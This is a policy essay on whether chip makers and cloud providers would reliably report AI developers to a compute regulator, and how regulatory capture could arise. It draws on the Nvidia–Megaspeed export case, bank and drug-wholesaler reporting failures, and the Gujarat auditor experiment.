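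For a company that size, then, even a remote threat to its export rights should outweigh the profit on any one illegal sale, if the company believes the threat. It may not, because stopping Nvidia's exports would also cut off allied countries and damage an industry the government wants to promote. Prison is a more believable threat because jailing an executive doesn't interrupt the supply of chips, but prosecutors have to prove that the executive broke the law wilfully.

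The damage to a company's reputation depends on whom it has harmed. In *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (2008), Jonathan Karpoff, Scott Lee and Gerald Martin found that US companies caught misstating their accounts lost about 7.5 times as much from damaged reputation as from all the legal penalties. But in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (2005), Karpoff, John Lott and Eric Wehrly found that companies that had broken environmental laws lost about as much share value as they faced in legal penalties, so almost none of the loss came from reputation. This is probably because investors and customers punish a company that has cheated them, while polluters mostly harm other people. A cloud provider that kept quiet about an undeclared training run would look more like a polluter, and some of its customers might even like its discretion.

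### A few large customers, some of them part-owned

A bank can close almost any single account with little effect on its revenue, but AI suppliers often rely on a few large customers. In the quarter to July 2025, two direct customers supplied 39% of Nvidia's revenue, according to its filing with the US securities regulator. These were probably server makers or distributors buying for several data-centre owners, so the figure overstates Nvidia's dependence on any one final user. CoreWeave's dependence is clearer, since it disclosed before going public in March 2025 that Microsoft had provided 62% of its 2024 revenue. Microsoft is far larger than CoreWeave but also has a large exposure to one customer. In January 2026 it told investors that OpenAI accounted for about 45% of the $625 billion of contracted commercial business it had still to deliver.

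Long contracts make it slightly less risky for a firm to report a customer, because a developer that has committed to years of payments can't leave immediately, though it can still sign its next contract with a competitor.

Several suppliers also own part of the developers they would be watching. In January 2025 the staff of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition and consumer law, published *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*. It examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The three cloud companies had invested more than $20 billion in these partnerships. They received rights to a share of the developers' equity and revenue, and some rights to be consulted or to exercise control. The developers had to spend a large part of the money on the investor's own cloud.

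A cloud provider has more to lose from reporting a customer it partly owns. After OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27% of it. If a report by Microsoft led to an investigation that cut OpenAI's value by $10 billion, Microsoft's stake would fall by about $2.7 billion, even if OpenAI kept renting as many chips. That is far more than any fine legislators have proposed for poor record keeping.

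Owning a stake can also help a provider find out what a developer is doing. The FTC staff found that the partnerships could give cloud companies sensitive technical and business information that an ordinary supplier wouldn't get. A provider that owns part of a developer may therefore be unusually well informed but also reluctant to report what it knows. It would lose money if the developer's model caused a disaster, which gives it some reason to object in private, but the regulator wouldn't learn anything from a private objection.

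### Nvidia and Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company, grew out of a Chinese gaming business and became Nvidia's largest buyer in Southeast Asia, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling*. It reportedly acquired between $4.6 billion and $4.8 billion of Nvidia hardware from 2023 on, including more than 136,000 chips (EconoTimes' *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request*, 2026). US authorities are investigating whether Megaspeed broke export controls by helping to move restricted chips into China. Megaspeed denies the allegation. As of 1 December 2026, no charges or court filings were public, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026).

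A bank would probably have rated Megaspeed a high-risk customer. Singapore corporate records show that its assets grew about 90-fold in a year, to almost $3 billion at the end of 2024, while its revenue rose from nothing to $294 million (MPR News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns after his affair raises national security concerns*, 2026). Fast growth is common among AI data-centre companies and doesn't prove wrongdoing, but it is a reason to ask who is paying and where the chips are going.

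The government seems to have started asking before Nvidia stopped selling. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026) gives the official order of events:

- In 2024, Commerce opened an investigation after its own monitoring picked up suspicious activity.
- In May 2025, its investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed.
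- In June 2025, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. In the same month, BIS agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed in person.
- The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that Nvidia staff had visited Megaspeed's data centres in Malaysia and reported no evidence of diversion. But he said some equipment was still boxed, and the staff got the impression that Megaspeed "did not want us to look at some of the boxes" (Malaysiakini, *Nvidia didn't find evidence chips sent to M'sia diverted*, 2026). Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, then stopped shipments. When a senator asked when Nvidia had told the Commerce Department, Huang said he didn't know the details (IANS, *Nvidia halted Megaspeed sales after chip checks*, 2026).

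On this account, Nvidia did roughly what a gatekeeper should. It checked a valuable customer, met resistance and stopped selling to it without waiting for proof. It is unclear whether Nvidia also acted as a whistleblower by telling the authorities. A supplier that quietly drops a suspicious customer protects itself, but the authorities may not learn about the hardware.

Press reports raise further doubts about how well the checks worked. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays findings by Bloomberg that Stanciuc's outlet had not verified. Malaysian trade records reportedly show that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 advanced Nvidia chips in November 2025, five months after the ban. Nvidia also reportedly gave US officials a count of the chips Megaspeed had bought through server makers and other partners that was 50,000 too low. Two of the eight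 data-centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited told Bloomberg that they had no Megaspeed hardware.

Nvidia says the ban has stayed in place, except for parts and replacements, which Commerce allowed. In mid-November 2025 it told Bloomberg that its inventory checks had found everything where it should be, and that it had asked the government whether to cut Megaspeed off and been told no. In November 2026 it described the diversion claims as "thoroughly investigated and debunked", according to China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026). These denials are hard to reconcile with a ban that began because the customer seemed to be hiding boxes. Later inspections could have cleared up the suspicion, but then it is unclear why the ban continued.

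None of this shows that Nvidia knowingly protected a smuggler. Huang testified that he didn't believe Megaspeed was diverting chips, and a Justice Department official told Newsweek that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by him or Nvidia (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). It is also easy to undercount when chips pass through several companies. Huang told senators that he believed smuggling happened further down the supply chain, and that knowing the final users was hard because "they're not my customers".

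The case also involves a personal conflict of interest. Huang has acknowledged an affair with a former Megaspeed executive, which he hadn't volunteered to Nvidia's board. He testified that Teter decided to stop shipments and that he himself learned of the decision later. If so, the conflict didn't affect that decision, but a company shouldn't rely on luck to prevent such influence. Its compliance staff need the power to drop a customer without asking anyone who has a personal or financial interest in keeping that customer. Nvidia has since created two senior compliance posts and a board committee on national security and export controls.

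The Megaspeed case is a fairly mild test of financial dependence. Megaspeed accounted for nearly 2% of Nvidia's worldwide data-centre sales in a year, according to a press estimate that Senator Cotton's office (2025) passed on to the Commerce Secretary. Losing that much revenue would have little effect on Nvidia. Nobody has yet seen what a chip firm or cloud provider would do about a customer that supplied a quarter of its revenue.

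### Firms that didn't look

TSMC's dealings with Huawei suggest that a supplier can fail as a gatekeeper even when little money is at stake. A chip made by TSMC was found in a Huawei processor, and the customer that had ordered it was reportedly Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, which denied doing business with Huawei. Gregory Allen, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, reported in 2025 that TSMC had made more than two million of the processor dies that ended up with Huawei. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo and reported it to the US government, but only after delivering the chips.

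Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC might face a fine of $1 billion or more. If a $1 billion fine is twice the value of the orders, the orders were worth about $500 million, or less than 0.6% of TSMC's revenue in 2024. TSMC seems unlikely to have knowingly risked its standing with the US government for so little. More likely, nobody at TSMC tried hard enough to find out why a little-known firm needed so many large AI processors.

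TD Bank saved money by limiting its checks for money laundering. In October 2024 it pleaded guilty in the United States to conspiracy to commit money laundering, among other crimes, and agreed to pay about $3 billion. According to the Justice Department, the bank's automated monitoring excluded 92% of its transactions by value, about $18.3 trillion, between 2018 and early 2024. Senior managers had kept the compliance budget flat while the bank grew. Three laundering networks moved more than $670 million through its accounts, and one launderer gave employees gift cards worth over $57,000.

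TD profited from not reporting customers mainly by saving on staff and software for years. It wasn't protecting its best customers, since a bank earns little from handling $670 million. A cloud provider could also choose to save money this way, by recording only what it needs for billing.

US drug wholesalers are a closer match to compute providers, because they sell a physical product to customers whom they must police. Since the 1970s, they have had to tell the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) about suspicious orders of controlled drugs, meaning those of unusual size, frequency or pattern. McKesson, one of the three largest wholesalers, paid $13.25 million in 2008 to settle claims that it had failed to report such orders. In the five years after that settlement, its Colorado warehouse processed more than 1.6 million orders for controlled drugs and reported 16 as suspicious, all connected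 to one episode, according to the Justice Department. McKesson paid another $150 million in 2017, less than 0.1% of a year's revenue.

Over about ten years, wholesalers shipped 20.8 million opioid pills to two pharmacies in Williamson, a West Virginia town of about 2,900 people. The wholesalers didn't need software to see that this was odd. In 2022, McKesson and its two main rivals settled thousands of lawsuits by state and local governments for up to $21 billion over 18 years, without admitting wrongdoing. That was enough to hurt the companies financially, but the deaths had already happened, and the executives who ignored the suspicious orders couldn't have known that the penalty would be so high.

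### Do large firms have enough to lose?

There is a reasonable case that firms would report paying customers. US banks and other firms file millions of suspicious activity reports a year, nearly all about their own paying customers, so gatekeepers can do it. They may even report too many when fines for failing to report are high. Known failures to report are also a biased sample, because newspapers rarely cover a supplier that turned away a bad order and told the authorities. A leading cloud provider also sells to governments and banks, which expect it to obey the law, and it would need their trust long after any one developer had left.

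I'd accept most of this for small customers.

A bank loses only some staff time when it reports a customer, because the report is secret, the account stays open, and any one customer brings in very little. A frontier developer may supply a large part of its cloud provider's revenue and would soon guess who had reported it. Banks' record of reporting customers is therefore weak evidence of whether cloud providers would report the customers that matter most to an AI safety regulator.

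A valuable licence did not keep TD Bank honest either. It was among the ten largest banks in the United States, and its penalty included a cap on the assets of its US retail business, which prevents it from growing there. McKesson needed a DEA registration for every warehouse and still repeated the conduct for which it had already paid a settlement. The people who run a company may not feel the risk even when the company has plenty to lose. In both companies, the savings or sales came every quarter, while the penalty came years later and fell partly on other managers.

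### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to change such incentives comes from factories in India. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year experiment with the environmental regulator of Gujarat and published it as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Gujarat required plants with a high potential to pollute to hire a private auditor, who measured their emissions and sent a report to the regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported high emissions could expect to lose the client.

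The researchers took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly chose 233 for a new system. The other 240 went on hiring their own auditors. For the chosen plants, four things changed:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, which was higher than most plants had been paying.
- Independent engineers revisited a random sample of plants soon after the audit and repeated the measurements.
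- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closer to the repeat measurements earned more.

The engineers also repeated some measurements at plants under the old system, so the researchers could tell how often ordinary auditors reported falsely. For particulates, a form of air pollution, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the legal limit, but the true share was 59%. The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, which real emissions wouldn't do. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the readings under the old system wrongly showed a plant as compliant.

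The new system cut these false reports by about 80%, which would bring 29% down to roughly 6%. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly when the plant didn't choose or pay them, so incompetence alone is unlikely to explain the false reports under the old system.

A separate survey after the experiment found that the plants' average emissions had fallen by 0.21 standard deviations compared with plants under the old system. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to lose from an accurate reading because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme cases.

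The experiment tested all the changes together, so it can't show cleanly how much each contributed. Random assignment without repeat measurements might have produced independent but lazy auditors. The result also depended on a regulator willing to punish plants, since honest reports would probably not have reduced pollution if the regulator had never acted on them.

### Screeners whom the customer doesn't pay

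A regulator can't copy the Gujarat system directly, because a developer pays its cloud provider for the use of chips as well as any checking, and no central pool could replace a $138 million order. But the regulator can have the provider supply billing records and technical readings to an outside inspector, assigned at random and paid from a levy, who would decide whether they matched the developer's declaration.

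Inspections needn't be expensive. If each one cost $100,000, inspecting 200 customers once a year would cost $20 million, and repeating a fifth of the inspections would add $4 million. That comes to $120,000 per customer, or about 0.09% of the price of a large training run. Finding inspectors may be harder than paying them, since most people who understand such workloads either work for a developer or cloud provider or want to work for one.

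Megaspeed has responded to the scandal in the usual way. It has hired a US law firm to conduct a "comprehensive census" of its chips and verify its export controls, MPR News reported. The firm may well do an honest job, but the company under investigation chose it and pays it, just as plants in Gujarat chose and paid their own auditors before the experiment. BIS could get a more credible count by choosing the firm itself and having a second team recount the chips at some of the sites.

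### Random inspection

Inspections raise the chance of being caught. If inspectors visit a fifth of 200 customers each year and find 80% of the breaches there, a customer in breach has a 16% chance of being caught in one year and about a 41% chance over three. The one-year chance would deter a cloud provider with a 20% margin if it faced a fine of twice the order's value, but not the chip firm with a 60% margin. With so few customers, a regulator could visit all of them every year and choose only the dates at random.

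More visits don't automatically help, however. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), the same four economists reported another experiment in Gujarat, which roughly doubled the inspection rate at randomly chosen plants. Inspectors cited more violations, but average emissions barely fell. The regulator's staff had already been inspecting many of the plants most likely to be extreme polluters, and the extra random visits mostly found smaller breaches that the regulator didn't punish. A compute regulator should probably keep some random visits, so that nobody can count on avoiding inspection, and send its best inspectors where the records look wrong.

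Inspectors also need the right to open the boxes. Nvidia's staff were visiting a customer, so they could only draw conclusions from its reluctance. Customers can also easily stage a site for an announced visit. Tom's Hardware mentions an accusation that the Chinese developer DeepSeek set up "ghost" data centres in Southeast Asia to pass audits and then shipped the chips elsewhere.

### Rewards for whistleblowers

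Employees may gain from reporting a violation even when their company profits from silence. If the law gives informants 10% of a fine and a chip firm is fined $200 million, the informant receives $20 million, far more than most compliance officers earn in a career. In 2025, Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner proposed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would give people who report export violations 10% to 30% of the resulting fines.

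Evidence from corporate fraud suggests that people report more when they are rewarded for it. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010). In healthcare, where a federal law gives informants a share of money recovered for the government, employees exposed 41% of the cases. In industries where such rewards weren't generally available, they exposed 14%. The industries differ in other ways, but the gap is large. An anonymous tip also led Singapore to open a fraud inquiry into servers that probably contained Nvidia chips, according to Fortune's *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* (2025).

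With AI safety rules, there may be no single employee who knows enough to report a violation. An engineer at a cloud provider might see one job running on 30,000 chips without knowing whether the developer had declared it. A public list of declared runs would solve this but reveal commercial plans, so the regulator could instead offer a confidential service that checks an employee's report against the declarations. Rewards based on fines also fail when the fines are small. Few people would risk their careers for $5,000, which is ten per cent of SB 1047's $50,000 fine for a first violation.

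### Matching the records

A regulator can make it much riskier for companies to stay silent by collecting the same facts from several of them. Chip firms would report how many chips they delivered and to whom. Clouds would report the chips they hold and the chip-hours they sell to each large customer, and developers would report what they use. Suppose a chip firm reports delivering 100,000 chips to a cloud, which reports renting out 70,000 and keeping 20,000 idle. The regulator knows to ask about the other 10,000. If the cloud reports that a developer rented 70,000 chips and the developer declares 40,000, the regulator knows to ask about the missing 30,000.

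Tax authorities have relied on third-party reporting for decades. The US Internal Revenue Service estimates that people misreport about 1% of income when an employer reports it and withholds the tax, and about 55% of income that nobody else reports. Withholding explains part of the difference, but people misreport only about 6% of income when others report it and don't withhold most of the tax.

Journalists have already tried a version of this on Megaspeed. Bloomberg found the alleged gap of 50,000 chips by comparing Nvidia's count with other evidence, and the allegation that imports continued after the ban is based on Malaysian trade records. BIS could make such comparisons routinely, with better data.

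Matching companies' reports works less well when the companies share an interest. A chip firm that owns part of a cloud provider, or a cloud provider that owns part of a developer, has more reason to agree on a false number, although a joint lie also requires more people to keep the secret. Google designs its chips and runs both the data centres and the models, so the regulator would have to compare its reports with those of its manufacturers and electricity suppliers. The regulator could then detect missing chips or unexplained power use, but not an undeclared training run on chips that Google has reported.

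Someone also has to make the comparison. Throughout the opioid crisis, manufacturers and wholesalers had to send the DEA records of their opioid shipments, down to the individual pharmacy, so the agency had the figures for Williamson while the pills were still arriving. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general concluded that the DEA had been slow to respond to the crisis and had not made good use of its data.

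## Could the gatekeepers gain influence over the regulator?

The DEA had the opioid shipping figures but made poor use of them. Regulators can also fail through regulatory capture, when they come to serve the interests of the firms they oversee or depend on. People usually worry about capture by the regulated companies. If a government relies on chip firms and cloud providers to police AI developers, those firms could capture the regulator too.

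### Three parties instead of two

Most accounts of regulation involve a regulator and a target. *Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries* (Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal, 2017) added a third party, the intermediary, which works directly or indirectly with the regulator to affect the target's behavior. Here the target is the developer and the intermediary is the cloud provider or chip firm. Regulators turn to intermediaries for staff, access, expertise, independence and legitimacy. Cloud providers have plenty of access and expertise, but their independence is doubtful because developers pay them and some own part of a developer.

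Abbott and his co-authors define capture as one party dominating another so that the second can no longer do its regulatory job freely. With three parties, this can happen in four ways:

- The developer dominates the regulator.
- The developer dominates the cloud, which then accepts thin explanations or asks the regulator for rules that suit its customer.
- The cloud dominates the regulator.
- The regulator dominates the cloud, for example by setting up a screening scheme mainly to look active.

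Even without corruption, a cloud provider can influence the regulator by pressing for rules that are cheap to follow. Abbott and colleagues give the example of inspection firms, which prefer checking documents to visiting sites and so urge regulators to write rules that documents can satisfy. Cloud providers would probably favour duties that they can meet from billing records. Such duties also have advantages for the public, so the regulator can't dismiss them just because the firms like them, but it should keep its right to visit sites.

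An intermediary can also make regulatory capture harder, since a developer that has won over the regulator must still win over the cloud provider. This protection disappears when the same company is both the developer and the cloud provider.

### Depending on the firms' data

Credit rating agencies are private firms that grade how likely borrowers are to repay. Financial regulators wrote these grades into their own rules, including those on how much capital banks must hold. After the 2008 financial crisis, many people blamed the agencies for rating risky products as safe, and governments promised to rely on them less. Kruck (2017), in *Asymmetry in Empowering and Disempowering Private Intermediaries*, found that the attempt was costly and barely reduced the agencies' power. Regulators had few substitutes for the ratings, and investors kept using them. Tighter supervision may even have helped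 the agencies by confirming their place in the system.

Kruck argues that an intermediary is harder to remove if it was powerful to begin with, if the regulator gave it a lot of authority, and if the arrangement has lasted a long time. The large cloud providers were powerful before anyone thought of using them as regulators, but legislators can still control the other two conditions. Requiring a cloud provider to file usage records gives it far less authority than letting it decide which training runs are acceptable.

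Kruck also warns that regulators with a capable intermediary tend to neglect their own skills. A compute regulator can't produce a cloud provider's billing records, but its own engineers could interpret them and compare them with chip deliveries and electricity use. Cutting those engineers after a few years without problems would be a mistake.

Officials who need a firm's data also come into regular contact with the firm. BIS needed Nvidia's sales records to investigate Megaspeed. In 2025 the investigators were told to clear all contact with Nvidia through Jeffrey Kessler, the political appointee who runs BIS, according to YAC News' *U.S. officials restricted Nvidia chip-smuggling inquiry after lawyer's call* (2026). The Commerce Department hasn't said who gave the instruction. Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, had called Kessler some weeks earlier. That August, Teter emailed the agents that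 Kessler had allowed Nvidia to contact them.

Nobody has shown that the call led to the instruction, or that the instruction changed the case. A Commerce official said Kessler told the agents to handle it by the book. Nvidia says Teter was providing information and trying to help stop illegal shipments. That may well be true. Part of the difficulty is that a firm that supplies evidence has a good reason to call the head of the agency. A public log of such calls would help, and so would a rule letting career investigators request records without a political appointee's approval.

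### Writing the standards

A firm can also shape official rules by setting a standard before the regulator does. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that Nvidia had told foreign cloud companies to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China. About a week later, BIS announced its own rule, which used a very different test.

A cloud that rents out H100s at $2 an hour and earns $1 billion a year, 49% of it from Chinese customers, would pass Nvidia's test. But the $490 million from those customers would rent about 28,000 chips year-round, roughly 37 times the BIS threshold. A small cloud that rents out 500 chips, all to one Chinese company, would fail Nvidia's test but stay below the BIS threshold.

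BIS therefore doesn't seem to have copied Nvidia. Its test also suits its purpose better than Nvidia's, since the amount of computing matters more than the share of revenue. An AI safety regulator could find it harder to ignore an industry standard if it started work after cloud providers had spent two years screening customers in their own way. Changing the test would mean rewriting everyone's forms and software, and the providers would know much better than the regulator what that would cost.

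### Staff who change sides

A compute regulator would have to recruit from a small pool of engineers, many of whom work for the firms it depends on. Some would expect to return to those firms. The usual fear is that they will be lenient with future employers, but they might also be strict to show how skilled they are.

Evidence links the prospect of a private job to both tougher and more lenient regulation. *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan et al., 2015) followed 336 lawyers at the US securities regulator and found that, overall, the prospect of a private job went with tougher enforcement, though there were signs of leniency among some of the lawyers. In contrast, *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) found that US patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them.

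The difference may be partly due to visibility. A lawyer who wins a fraud case shows their skill to other law firms, while hardly anyone except the applicant notices a patent examiner's decision. An engineer who decides in private whether a developer's explanation makes sense is more like the examiner. Having a second reviewer for each decision would reduce the risk. A ban on joining a firm within a year or two of handling its files would also reduce it, but would put off some of the people the regulator most needs.

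### Too important to punish

The US Justice Department has held back from prosecuting gatekeepers whose failure might hurt others. In 2005 the audit firm KPMG admitted helping clients evade tax with fraudulent shelters. Arthur Andersen had collapsed three years earlier, leaving four large audit firms, and convicting KPMG might have left only three. Prosecutors accepted $456 million and agreed to drop the charge if KPMG complied with the agreement. The attorney general said that convicting an organisation can harm innocent workers and even the national economy.

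In 2012, HSBC paid about $1.9 billion and avoided trial over failures in its anti-money-laundering controls and breaches of sanctions. Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee reported in 2016 that the Justice Department's leaders, out of concern for the financial system, had overruled prosecutors who wanted to charge the bank. The staff weren't neutral, since they were investigating a Democratic administration, but they relied on internal records.

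Officials have also been slow to act against diversion of Nvidia's chips. In May, August and November 2026, President Trump approved curbs on companies suspected of diverting them to China, according to Caputo and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*. Their six unnamed sources said that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Kessler resisted, and that Lutnick warned of a trade war. A Commerce spokesperson denied that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had confronted Lutnick about this, and did not immediately comment on the rest.

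Officials who feared a trade war did not necessarily fear hurting Nvidia. They may also have simply believed the company's argument. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had long said that selling China older chips would keep it dependent on American technology, and Caputo and Curi write that this largely convinced Trump and Lutnick. Officials may be right to accept a company's argument, but the concern is that Huang could make his case to the president in person, while few critics of the argument could do the same.

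The licensing figures leave it unclear whether BIS favoured the chip firms. Stanciuc notes that The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Kessler had pressed staff to speed up approvals, sometimes over other agencies' objections. But by 11 May 2026, BIS had approved 879,868 chips, about a quarter of the more than 3.4 million that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell to companies with Chinese ties, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). A wholly captured agency would presumably have approved more, unless the firms had asked for more than they expected to get.

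A compute regulator should have penalties it can use without cutting off innocent customers. It could fine the provider, bar individual managers, or forbid new frontier contracts while existing ones continue.

### The lobbying over cloud identity checks

In 2023, two of the largest cloud providers took different public positions on identifying customers. Microsoft asked for know-your-customer rules for very large AI customers. Amazon's security chief, Stephen Schmidt, and Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, wrote a report for a committee of industry executives that advises the White House on telecommunications. In it, they opposed the plan to identify foreign cloud customers.

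They argued that state-backed hackers would easily get round identity checks and that the trade in false identities would grow. They thought cost and legal risk would discourage smaller firms from looking for abuse on their own networks, The Record reported. They proposed a joint task force of officials and companies to guide security practice, and suggested that its work could shape any identity rule, which would give the industry a part in writing the rule it opposed.

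OpenAI and the RAND Corporation, a think tank, sided with Microsoft. Semafor called a planned reporting rule for large computing purchases a win for both.

Self-interest does not fully explain these positions. Amazon fought a rule that would have made it check a huge number of ordinary accounts, but it might have profited from that rule, because fixed compliance costs favour large clouds. Microsoft and OpenAI could expect a rule on large training runs to burden newer competitors, but Microsoft's proposal would also have put its own data centres under licence and exposed OpenAI to the same reports as everyone else. RAND had no cloud business to protect.

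The positions also conflict less than they seem, since Amazon's report dealt with small accounts and Microsoft was mainly concerned with frontier training. A company could sensibly oppose checks on millions of small customers and support them for the largest 200. Microsoft also had a seat on the advisory committee that unanimously approved the report's recommendations.

A better test of a lobbyist's argument is whether people without the same interest also make it. Privacy groups also worried about the collection of customers' identities. Mark Montgomery, who had run a cybersecurity commission created by Congress, was disappointed with the report and feared it would be hard to tell cloud companies to do anything. He told The Record that officials had kept the identity checks in the national cybersecurity strategy despite relentless pressure. Commerce still never finished the rule, but the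 government changed, so it is hard to say how much the lobbying contributed.

In the 522 comments on the 2024 draft, companies mainly asked for fewer customers to check and more allowance for cost. The comments can't show how much influence the companies had, because there is no final rule to compare with the draft.

The November 2026 export rule may provide a better test. It took effect before anyone could comment, which limited the industry's formal influence on the first version. Morrison Foerster has since advised companies to consider whether to raise concerns, directly or through trade associations, and named the computing threshold and the method for adding up linked data centres as key issues for comment. If BIS changes either one after comments close in January 2027, outsiders can compare the new text with what each company requested.

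### Screening a competitor

Amazon, Google and Microsoft all rent out computing power and develop AI models. A screening duty would require them to question their own competitors. Semafor gave the example of a start-up that rents from Microsoft to build a rival to ChatGPT. Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, would have to report the start-up to the government.

The start-up has more to fear from delay and the questions that come before the report than from the report itself, which might do little harm. If the cloud provider's compliance team asks for one more document every week for a month, the start-up pays for idle chips throughout and releases its model a month late. The regulator would struggle to tell whether the team was hostile or just thorough, because it would ask much the same questions either way.

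There seems to be no documented case of a cloud provider using identity checks in this way, which isn't surprising since no such duty covers American developers. The nearest evidence comes from Amazon's online shop, where Amazon sells its own goods alongside those of independent sellers. The European Commission was concerned that Amazon used the sellers' private sales data to help its own retail business. In December 2022 Amazon promised to stop using the data for that purpose, and the Commission closed the case without finding that Amazon had broken the law.

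A cloud already learns a good deal about its rivals just by renting to them. Screening should add as little as possible to that.

| Fact about the customer | Would the cloud normally know it? | Who needs it for AI safety rules? |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips and rental dates | Yes, from the contract | The cloud and the regulator |
| Owners | Rarely | The regulator, which can certify the customer |
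| Size and purpose of the planned model | Only if the customer says so | The regulator |
| Computing rented from other clouds | Not reliably | The regulator |
| Results of safety tests | No | The regulator |

Most of the sensitive facts can therefore go straight from the developer to the regulator. The cloud provider would receive a certificate and a limit on computing use, and would report the developer if it exceeded the limit. The provider would be less able to notice when an explanation makes no technical sense, so the regulator would need engineers who can.

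Three further safeguards would cover what the cloud still learns.

A cloud provider could put the people who screen customers in a separate compliance unit, apart from those who build models or sell computing, with its own records and managers. The British telecoms company BT tried a similar separation in 2006, when it set up Openreach as a division to run its local network and serve BT's rivals on equal terms. Ten years later the regulator, Ofcom, concluded that BT still had too much influence over Openreach's decisions, and in 2017 BT agreed to make it a legally separate company. A compliance unit would have the same weakness if its budget and bonuses depended on the cloud provider's chief executive.

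The law could forbid cloud providers from using screening information for any other purpose, including product plans and investment decisions. The EU's Digital Markets Act already bars the platforms it designates from using business customers' non-public data to compete with them, and lists cloud computing among the services it can cover. Breaches are hard to prove, because an executive who has seen a rival's training dates can't forget them. Access logs and tight limits on who sees the information would probably help more than the prohibition alone.

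Under an equal-treatment rule, a cloud provider would apply the same questions and deadlines to every large customer, including its own AI laboratory and any developer it part-owns. If it cleared its partner in three days and a competitor in 20, the regulator could ask why. A provider may have only ten such customers, too few to compare average clearance times reliably, so officials would have to read the individual files. A customer that suspected unfair treatment would also need a body that could act on its complaint within days.

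### When the government takes a share

The US government has a financial interest in some chip sales. It lets Nvidia sell H200s to approved Chinese customers under licence, but the chips, which TSMC makes in Taiwan, must first pass through the United States. The government charges a 25% tariff when they enter (AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026). Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) describes the detour as a way to collect the money. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may be why the government taxes an import instead.

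Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of these licensed products to China in the quarter to 25 October 2026. If the tariff applied to the full sales value, it raised

25% × $2.4 billion = $600 million.

That is about three times what BIS spent in all of 2024. But the money doesn't go to BIS, and four such quarters would add only about 0.05% to federal revenue.

Nvidia has since stopped these shipments without explaining why. Beijing had already restricted imports, and about 600,000 H200s were reportedly waiting in Hong Kong. The licences and the tariff remain, so the US government's stake is now mostly in possible future sales.

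The tariff could make the government more willing to license chip sales but stricter about smuggling. Refusing a licence for $1 billion of chips would cost the government up to $250 million in tariff revenue, and it collects no tariff on smuggled chips.

Revenue alone doesn't explain recent events. If it were driving policy, the Treasury should have been the department most reluctant to restrict sales, but Bessent pushed for curbs on diversion, and BIS says his department helped write the November rule. Bessent did say on 20 November that older chips needed no further restrictions, according to Broadband Breakfast. Those chips bring in the tariff, so his statement could reflect a wish to protect revenue, but it could also reflect a belief that the existing limits were enough.

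The same problem could arise with a levy on chip-hours to pay for AI safety oversight. If the regulator kept whatever the levy raised, its budget would grow with the amount of computing, and stopping a large training run would cost it money. Legislators could avoid this by fixing the budget and then adjusting the rate to raise that amount.

### Would the regulator be freer without them?

A few large firms are easier to supervise than many small ones. FinCEN has about 350 staff for some 335,000 firms and others that file reports, or about one for every 960. A compute regulator with 30 staff could assign four to each of the five biggest owners of AI compute and still have ten left. It could also get to know each firm's systems well enough to notice when a report looks wrong.

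The drawback of having few gatekeepers is that the regulator can't easily replace any of them. A banking regulator can close a small bank that misbehaves and let its customers move elsewhere, but the customers of a very large cloud provider might have nowhere to go. The regulator also hears fewer independent opinions about what a rule would cost, although large cloud providers don't always ask for the same thing, as Amazon and Microsoft showed in 2023.

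A regulator that avoided intermediaries would still depend on industry, because it would have to get its information from developers. The US aviation regulator relied heavily on Boeing employees to certify the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. A House committee concluded in 2020 that Boeing had withheld crucial information, and that employees authorised to act for the regulator had failed to pass on what they knew. No outside company held a second set of records that might have exposed this.

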